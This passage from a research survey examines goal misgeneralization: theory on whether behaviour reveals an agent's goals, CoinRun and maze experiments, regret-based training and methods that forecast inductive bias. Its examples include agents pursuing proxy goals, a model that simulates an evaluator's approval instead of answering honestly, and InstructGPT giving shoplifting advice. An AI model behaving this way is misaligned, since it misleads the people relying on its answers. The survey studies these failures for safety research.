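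If developers know that their method's inductive bias makes it return honest agents whenever such agents fit the data, the theorem's premise is false and the theorem doesn't apply. But a bias may also favour the simulator, so it isn't enough to know that training is biased. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training "would be an important advance". Without such a theory, developers have to measure the bias in experiments.

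Another way around the theorem is to use evidence from inside the network, because the theorem only covers training methods that respond to behaviour. Two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Collin Burns and others, who found directions in language models' internal activations that track whether a statement is true, without using labels for truth. Finding such a direction may not be enough to tell the agents apart, because an agent that simulates the engineer well may also represent whether the code is correct, since that is one cause of the engineer's verdict. We also need to know which of the represented quantities determines the answer.

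*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes changing the training data instead. Developers vary the quality of oversight across examples, tell the model the quality for each one, and after training ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The variation should rule out a model that always imitates one evaluator. But no training example has an ideal evaluator, so models that give the same answers at every level of oversight seen in training could still give different answers when asked what an ideal evaluator would approve. The proposal works only if models extrapolate as intended from the evaluators in training to an ideal one.

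*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that treats "the code is correct" and "the engineer calls the code correct" as different kinds of statement, so that users can ask about the fact rather than the opinion. Because the predictor uses the same language for things it has observed and things it hasn't, it should correctly interpret factual questions of a kind absent from its training. Friedl and colleagues maintain that their results also cover systems that only predict and have no goals. The two positions are compatible. If the predictor does generalize this way, its training favors honest answers over simulated ones. Whether it does is an empirical question about inductive bias.

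### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot and colleagues show that knowing exactly what utility an AI system maximizes may not be enough to predict its decisions after a shift, because the AI's beliefs about the new situation can depend on parts of its world model that its past behaviour never revealed.

The analysis assumes that the AI chooses whatever its internal causal model says is best, and that the AI is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts what follows each decision in the training environment. The observer has unlimited data on what the AI saw, what it decided and what utility resulted. For two decisions d and d*, the preference gap is the AI's expected utility from d minus its expected utility from d*. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is above zero in every world model that fits the data, the observer can rule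 out d*, which makes the AI at least weakly predictable.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure Z is 1 for some types and 0 for the others.

| Patient type | Blood pressure Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
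| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the data don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when Z is 1.

Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so its success rate among the new patients is between 40% and 100%. Treatment 0 works for type 4 and fails for type 1, so its success rate is between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

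Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table. In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients after the second drug, and treatment 0 works for 20%. In the second model, the figures are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An AI would therefore choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second.

Their first theorem generalizes this calculation to an AI that also observes a context c, such as the patient's age, before it decides. Suppose the shift fixes Z at the value z. For each decision, let

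- P be the share of training cases with both context c and Z = z,
- m be the average utility in those cases, and
- Q be the share of training cases in which Z had some other value.

The lowest and highest utilities that a grounded AI could expect from the decision are then

low = mP / (P + Q)

high = (mP + Q) / (P + Q)

The term mP comes from cases that the shift leaves unchanged. We don't know what happens to the cases in Q, so we get the lowest value by assuming that they all end up in context c with utility 0, and the highest by assuming that they all end up there with utility 1. The observer can rule out d* if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d*) for some other decision d. When this condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can always construct two world models that fit the data, where d* is better in one and not in the other.

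The medical example has no context, P is 0.4, and Q is 0.6. The average utility m is 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0, which gives the bounds above. With these success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1. Even if treatment 1 had always worked for patients with Z = 1 and treatment 0 had never worked for them, more than half of the training patients would need to have Z = 1.

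The theorem therefore yields predictions in this example only if the "new" condition was already common in training. Goal misgeneralization usually arises under conditions that were rare in training. If the coin almost never lies on the left in training, P is close to zero and the lower bound on the gap is close to −1, so the data barely constrain what the agent will choose when the coin is on the left.

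Data from several training environments can narrow the range, because the observer can use the best lower bound that any pair of environments provides. The range widens if the AI's model of the training environment is only approximately right. When Bellot and colleagues allow the model's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, one bound in the medical example falls from −0.4 to −0.55 and the other from −0.8 to −0.88.

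### Unspecified shifts, internal proxies and added structure

The second drug is an example of a precisely specified shift. An AI system will often know only that something has changed, for instance that patients at another hospital differ in blood pressure for unknown reasons. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows which variables are affected but nothing about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision the AI might make, whatever the data.

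The table shows why, because it lists how each type responds only at its actual blood pressure. Treatment 0 does better than treatment 1 only for type 3. For the other four types, the AI might believe that the change will reverse their blood pressure and that treatment 0 will then work and treatment 1 will fail. If so, it believes treatment 0 is better for everyone, and the gap in favour of treatment 1 is −1. An equally consistent set of beliefs makes treatment 1 better for everyone.

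Partial information about the shift can help. If the observer and the AI both know that 90% of the new patients will have Z = 1, but not why, the lower bounds are about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These bounds aren't tight, so the AI may be somewhat more predictable than they show.

The observer may also be wrong about the goal. Suppose the designers reward the AI for improving a biomarker Y, but the AI has internalized its own measure of health, Y*. If the two measures could be related in any way, the data wouldn't constrain the AI's choices. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that when the biomarker indicates health in training, the AI's own measure agrees with probability at least α.

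With α = 0.9, the guaranteed success rate of treatment 1, by the AI's measure, falls from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The highest possible rate for treatment 0 rises from 0.8 to 1, because the AI may see health where the biomarker shows disease. The lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The corresponding bound for treatment 0 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

Bounds of this form can't exceed zero, so this assumption alone never lets the observer rule out a decision. The observer also needs a limit on how often the AI classifies a patient as healthy when the biomarker shows disease. If that happens at most 10% of the time, the highest rate for treatment 0 is 0.82, and the bound for treatment 1 improves from −0.64 to −0.46. A close correlation in the training data still helps little if the new condition was rare in that data. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of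 the level are perfectly correlated in training, but only because every training level has the coin at the end.

Assumptions about causal structure can narrow the bounds much more. The bounds are wide because patients who naturally have Z = 1 may differ in hidden ways from those who don't. Suppose the observer knew that, in the AI's model, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the response to treatment. The patients with Z = 1 would then be representative of everyone. The AI would expect treatment 1 to work for all the new patients and treatment 0 for half of them, so the gap would be exactly 0.5 and the observer could predict treatment 1.

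Bellot and colleagues study the weaker assumption that there is no hidden common cause among patients who share the same value of an observed variable W. The success rates at each value of W then carry over to the new patients, and the only uncertainty is how common each value will be among them.

The observer has to justify such an assumption on grounds other than the behavioural data. The assumption is false in the hospital example, where treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. The AI must also share the assumption, because its decisions depend on its own model. Bellot and colleagues suggest that developers could tell the AI the assumption, and the AI would then update its model.

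### Why competence reveals beliefs but not goals

If an agent performs well under many shifts, its behaviour reveals much more about its world model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent learns which shift has occurred and responds optimally to each of a sufficiently rich set of shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

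The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts either rain or no rain, and scores 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells it that a machine will cause rain with probability α and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent thinks the natural chance of rain is p, it expects rain with probability α + (1 − α)p, and it forecasts rain when this exceeds one half. If it switches to forecasting rain at α = 1/6, then p must be 0.4. Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the model by repeating this with many combinations of interventions.

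The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. The theorem can fail for finely tuned environments, such as those in which some variable never changes the expected utility.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Levine describes a companion result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. If an agent can achieve goals made of n chained subgoals, an observer can extract the environment's transition probabilities from its policy with an error of order 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, though randomness makes the extracted model less accurate.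 *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is competent only at some goals, its policy doesn't determine every part of the model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem helps predict capabilities. For example, a medical classifier might learn from records in which a symptom and a disease occur together. A drug that suppresses the symptom would prevent the disease if the symptom causes it, but not if the disease causes the symptom. The correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, so no training method can guarantee good predictions after the drug is introduced unless it has further data or assumptions.

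The theorem doesn't make a similar prediction about goals, because it takes the utility as given. Suppose the forecaster cares three times as much about being right on dry days. It then forecasts rain only when it thinks the chance is above 75%, so the same switch at α = 1/6 implies that p is 0.7 instead of 0.4. The experimenter could measure how much the agent cares about dry days with a different machine that causes rain with probability α and prevents it otherwise. But this works only if the agent believes what the experimenter tells it and cares about the weather rather than, say, the next day's newspaper report. Levine notes that without further assumptions, many combinations of world model and goal are compatible with the same behaviour.

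The theorem also assumes that the agent generalizes correctly, which is what we want to predict. It applies to agents that do well by the intended utility under all the shifts. An agent that optimized a proxy just as robustly would also have to learn a causal model, but of the variables that influence the proxy. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on its variables, so the model is as useful for pursuing a proxy as for pursuing the intended goal. The agent in Friedl and colleagues' proof misgeneralizes even though it understands its environment perfectly.

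If researchers could read an agent's beliefs from its internal activations, they could use those beliefs and its behaviour to learn about its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins to do this by judging an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the true state of its environment. For example, an agent that walks away from an exit may still want to reach it if it believes the exit is in the direction it is walking.

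## Do agents learn the intended goal once the data single it out?

The results on ambiguous training data don't establish which agent a training run will produce. Experiments with games and mazes help to answer this, because the experimenter controls in how many training levels the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour. In theory a handful of these levels can be enough to identify the intended goal, but agents often need far more to learn it.

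### When no training level separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on modified versions of Procgen, a set of games that generate a new layout for every level, so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Each agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In CoinRun, the coin was visible and always at the end of the level, but agents could earn the full reward without using it. The coin seems to have had almost no effect on what they learned. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of CoinRun agents doesn't represent the coin at all.

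Langosco and colleagues also tested two mazes. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the other, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't succeed by learning a fixed position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line to reach it). The training data fit both seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, so whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on which goal the designers intended. What agents do in such cases depends on their inductive bias, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* measures across more than 100 training pipelines.

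Another experiment shows that a single training run can produce two different proxies. The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. An actor following the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent walked straight through every time it got there (n = 114). The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so using the critic to forecast the agent's behaviour would have given the wrong answer every time.

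### When the rewards reveal the goal but the agent learns a proxy

Even a perfect learner couldn't have worked out the intended goal from the rewards in CoinRun and the mazes, but it could have in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. The agent is rewarded for each chest but not for keys, so a learner could tell from the rewards from the start that only chests count. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, which made almost every key worth fetching. In the test levels, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

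The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone is a similar case. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. They point out that the training rewards contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

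These cases make sense because standard reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour in whatever direction raises the score, rather than inferring a reward function from the observed rewards. Whether it corrects a proxy goal depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. An agent that valued keys for their own sake lost little reward while keys were scarce, so training did little to correct it.

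Shah and colleagues also describe a case outside games. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". In every example, the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables. Gopher performed well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in "6 + 2", it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, which favours the intended reading, but the model followed the pattern in the examples.

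Establishing what the training data favoured is often harder. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it causes harm" lead to the same answers. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the feedback was wrong and this isn't goal misgeneralization, a question Shah and colleagues leave open.

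### How much separating data is enough?

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin, and higher shares helped further.

The proxy was harder to remove in the maze agents. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and enlarged this region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents generalized better as the region grew, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Once the region is larger than one square, an agent that simply goes to the corner misses some of the cheese, but an agent could still find it by searching the upper right part of the maze. Enlarging the region therefore rules out one location proxy but leaves a slightly different one.

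A similar change worked better in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to collect it anywhere in the level. These data don't single out the coin either, because they also fit the goal "take the coin if it's in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end". The agents generalized correctly anyway, presumably because training favours the simpler goal. Identifiability can't explain why agents generalized correctly in CoinRun but not with small regions in the maze.

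As in the earlier example of a coin misplaced in one level in a thousand, rare separating levels identify the goal but give the agent little incentive to learn it. If a share p of CoinRun levels have a randomly placed coin, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10p points per level on average, compared with one that always gets the coin. The actual loss is smaller because some coins lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that an agent trained with the coin at the end picked up the coin in 59% of levels with random placement, so it would lose about 4.1p points per level.

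| Share of separating levels (p) | Average loss if the agent misses every misplaced coin | Average loss if it picks up 59% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.41 points |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.08 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.004 points |

For comparison, an agent that falls into a pit in one level out of a hundred loses 0.1 points. At p = 2%, an end-runner that dies several times in every hundred levels can gain more by jumping slightly better than by learning to pursue the coin.

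Yet 2% was enough to change the agents' behaviour substantially. One likely reason is that once an agent handles the ordinary levels almost perfectly, 0.08 points may be most of what it can still gain. The pressure to learn the right goal is then weak but persistent, and whether the agent learns that goal depends on how long training lasts and how strongly its inductive bias favours the proxy.

### Training against the worst case

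Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing an agent's worst-case regret instead of maximizing its average score. An agent's regret in a level is the best score any policy could achieve there minus the agent's score. The CoinRun agent that always runs to the end has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 10 in a level where it misses the coin. If such levels are rare, its average regret is small, but its worst-case regret is still 10.

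If a tolerance of 0.1 points applied to worst-case regret instead of the average score, it would therefore rule out the end-runner, however rare those levels are. Suppose an adversary picks levels to maximize the agent's regret. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent misses the reward, so the agent can reduce its regret only by going for the coin.

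Let V(π, θ) be the expected score of policy π in level θ. The regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π', θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π'. A minimax regret policy makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, its expected score is within ε of the best possible for every distribution of levels.

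The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and its average regret is at most ε for any mix of levels. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of optimal for every distribution of levels is within ε of minimax regret.

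Training on the average score has no such guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculate that if a share β of the later levels separate the goals, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses more than C in each of them, its average score falls short of the best by more than βC.

The minimax theorem doesn't refer to inductive bias or to any particular proxy, so trainers can rely on it without knowing which proxy an agent might learn. But they must be able to generate separating levels, even if they can't recognize them, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well get the reward wrong in such rare cases. The theorem also assumes that training finds a policy with nearly minimal worst-case regret, so the question becomes whether training can find such a policy rather than whether it selects the right goal.

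The guarantee becomes weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant about the level. If it has to choose between two doors and nothing indicates which one hides the cheese, some regret is unavoidable. Training then gives the agent no incentive to reduce its regret below that amount in other levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of maximizing the worst-case score without using regret, but the agents didn't even learn to play ordinary levels. An adversary that selects mazes for low scores can choose ones in which walls cut off the cheese, and agents can learn nothing from those. In most runs, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze.

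### Regret-based training in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training drew new levels from this fixed mix. The two regret-based methods kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels it has already drawn from the mix. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels in its collection, such as adding a wall, which produces many variants of a useful level.

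| Environment | Proxy | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All methods succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Most methods did better than ordinary training at very low shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

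When the agents failed, they usually still scored well on ordinary levels but collected the proxy's reward on levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal.

Ordinary training failed even when the data contained enough evidence to identify the intended goal. In the cheese-in-the-corner experiment, agents trained for 200 million steps at 128 steps per level, or about 1.56 million levels. They still misgeneralized when 1% of those levels, more than 15,000, had the cheese in a random place. An observer could decide between "cheese" and "corner" from a single level in which an agent reached one and not the other.

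More training helped only up to a point. In the dish environment, with one separating level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. With even fewer separating levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

The clearest evidence that identifiability isn't the deciding factor comes from changing how the dish appears in the agent's input. That input is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one type of object. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The five extra copies add no information, so the data determine the goal equally well without them. When only one grid marked the dish, all the methods were fairly robust even with few separating levels. Adding copies made ordinary training much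 more likely to produce dish-seekers, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before. Forecasting how an ordinarily trained agent will generalize therefore requires knowing how its input represents the dish, as well as how many levels separate the goals.

The regret-based methods also fail in some cases, mostly because they only approximate the theorem's adversary. The theorem applies however rare separating levels are, but every practical method except ACCEL with exact regret stopped working when the share of separating levels fell too low. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments even with one separating level in 100,000. When there are no separating levels, replay cannot find any, but ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests, because it could then create separating levels itself.

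Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed it with a program that solves each maze, but *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable for many complex tasks, so practical methods have to approximate it. The approximation in the grid worlds was the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current score. In levels with few chests, agents seldom scored high by luck, so the estimate missed much of their regret. ACCEL then filled its collection with the wrong levels, so its greater flexibility became a disadvantage.

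### Asking which goal is intended

If the training rewards don't separate the goals, someone who knows the intended goal could supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues do this with an algorithm called ACE. The agent first trains on the usual CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and records what it sees. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In their experiment, one corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at a typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the intended reward function, which the agent then uses to train for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

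Armstrong and colleagues tested the result on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. An agent that blindly moved and jumped to the right got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the ordinary trained agent got it 59.1% of the time. The agent with the human-approved reward function reached 71.7%. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidate reward functions, and so needed no human choice, reached 65.4%. The ACE agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind, so better survival skills don't explain all of the improvement.

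The person's choice provides one bit of information, which is enough only if one of the two candidates is the intended goal. That worked in CoinRun, where the important ambiguity is between two simple goals. But CoinRun is the only environment in the paper, and the algorithm is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins would succeed, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from a wrong goal and how many from pits and monsters.

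Trinh and colleagues let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help while playing, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. If the internal state doesn't represent the coin, it can't indicate that the coin is in an unusual place.

A language model can also provide the feedback. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to supervise the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's routes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in these mazes. They then recorded the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 choose between the routes in 1,800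 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer.

The mouse finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's own reward. It generalized better than a mouse trained normally throughout for seven of the region sizes tested (2 to 7, and 9), with the largest gain at size 4. Each comparison is between individual agents, so the differences at particular sizes may be partly due to chance. As identifiability predicts, the feedback made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The reward model had learned to penalize a mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, but that situation never arose in the size-1 mazes where the mouse finished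 its training.

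## What decides between goals that fit equally well?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias of the training process determines which one an agent pursues. If the bias is regular enough, researchers could measure it on some agents and use it to predict the goals of others.

### Red crosses, red things or crosses

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young measure this bias in agents that walk through small mazes to a coloured shape. An agent rewarded only for reaching a red cross may have learned to seek red crosses, red things or crosses. To find out, Brown and Young put two other objects in a maze, such as a blue cross and a red ring, and record which one the agent reaches first.

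In the first group, 108 agents trained in mazes that contained only the goal object. Twelve had one goal throughout, and the other 96 began as copies of those twelve and then trained on a second goal. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained distractors, objects that had no effect on the reward. Each of the 298 agents was then tested 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 test objects.

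The agents mostly chose consistently between new objects, though training gave them no reason to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the gap between two objects' scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the object it chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So a short list of scores can summarize an agent that someone has already tested, but predicting those scores from the agent's training is harder.

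Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than one trained only on the red cross.

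### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates how training changes ten numbers that represent the agent's values, instead of simulating the whole neural network.

The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The ten latent variables form a second list, w. The value of an object to the agent is

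v = φ · Sw

where S is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. It determines how fast training changes the value of each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects a and b, the agent reaches a, b or neither with probabilities proportional to exp(vₐ), exp(v_b) and 1.

Suppose a stage of training has only the goal object g in the maze, and let p be the probability that the agent reaches it. The method simulates this stage by adjusting w in small steps that increase p + τh(p), where the entropy h(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The entropy term stops the goal's value from growing forever, and the sum is largest when that value is 1/τ. The next stage starts from the resulting w.

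Every step changes w in the same direction, so the end point has a simple formula:

w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − v_g) / |Sᵀφ_g|² ] Sᵀφ_g

Here v_g is the goal's value before the stage, and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface, and training projects w onto it, moving w to the nearest point. Two stages of training are two projections in a row.

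Brown and Young fit only 57 numbers to data: 55 entries of S, τ, and a starting value for w. All 298 agents share these hyperparameters, although each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters of its own.

The formula implies that when training raises the goal's value, the value of any other object changes by a fixed fraction of that rise. With the fitted hyperparameters and a red cross as the goal, that fraction is 63% for a blue cross and 25% for a red ring. The table shows the formula's values for two agents. Reaching neither object has a value of 0.

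| Object | Trained on a red cross only | Trained on a red diamond, then a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | −0.94 | 1.86 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| Red ring | −1.34 | −0.16 |

Both agents finish training on the same goal and value it equally, but the forecasts for a maze with a blue cross and a red ring are opposite. If they reach one of the two objects, the first agent should choose the blue cross 87% of the time, and the second should choose the red ring 65% of the time.

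The difference arises because the second agent had already learned to value red from the red diamond. It therefore valued the red cross at −0.04 at the start of the second stage, compared with −1.38 for an untrained agent. It had less left to learn, so the cross shape gained less value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that is later added to the light.

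### How accurate are the forecasts?

Brown and Young measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. In the most demanding test, they fit the hyperparameters only on agents with one stage of training and then predict the choices of agents with two stages.

| Forecasting method | Average error on two-stage agents |
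|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 |
| Same, but without effects of one feature on another | 0.207 |
| Same, but considering only the last stage | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 |

The full method roughly halves the error of a blind guess without using data from any two-stage agent. The forecast specifies the shift and could have failed, so it meets most of the requirements for a useful prediction. When Brown and Young fitted the method to all their data, it correctly identified the preferred object in 88% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The order of the stages mattered less than the individual examples suggest, since ignoring it raised the error on the full data only from 0.151 to 0.153.

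These forecasts depend on having measured S in similar agents. Brown and Young used one convolutional network architecture and one training algorithm, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Other researchers had found that convolutional networks tend to favour shape over colour, so another architecture might need a quite different S. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't describe an agent that seeks red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general.

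Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, which sets chance elements such as the network's initial weights. They argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for this, but comparing similar histories doesn't directly show how much agents with the same history would differ.

### When the random seed decides

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they preferred the gem, so they seemed to favour colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates why, using more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. It also identifies a flaw in the original experiment: the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible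 about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The simplified version uses small mazes and pure colours, and both objects stay visible.

Even so, most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their seeds, strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

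The likely reason is how the agents receive colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through the red grid or the green grid and earn the same reward. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid, so an agent that relies on the green grid will head for the yellow gem.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from an arbitrary, seed-dependent choice between two grids.

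This explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If that is the true rate, a forecaster who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of never seeing this outcome.

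When the seed matters this much, a forecast such as "about half will prefer the green line" can be accurate even if nobody can say which half.

An agent may also pursue more than one goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. If so, an agent that picks the blue cross in 60 mazes out of 100 may be responding to some detail of those 60 mazes, rather than showing a mild preference for blue crosses. It would then pick the blue cross less often in mazes where that detail is rare. Brown and Young's scores average over mazes, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

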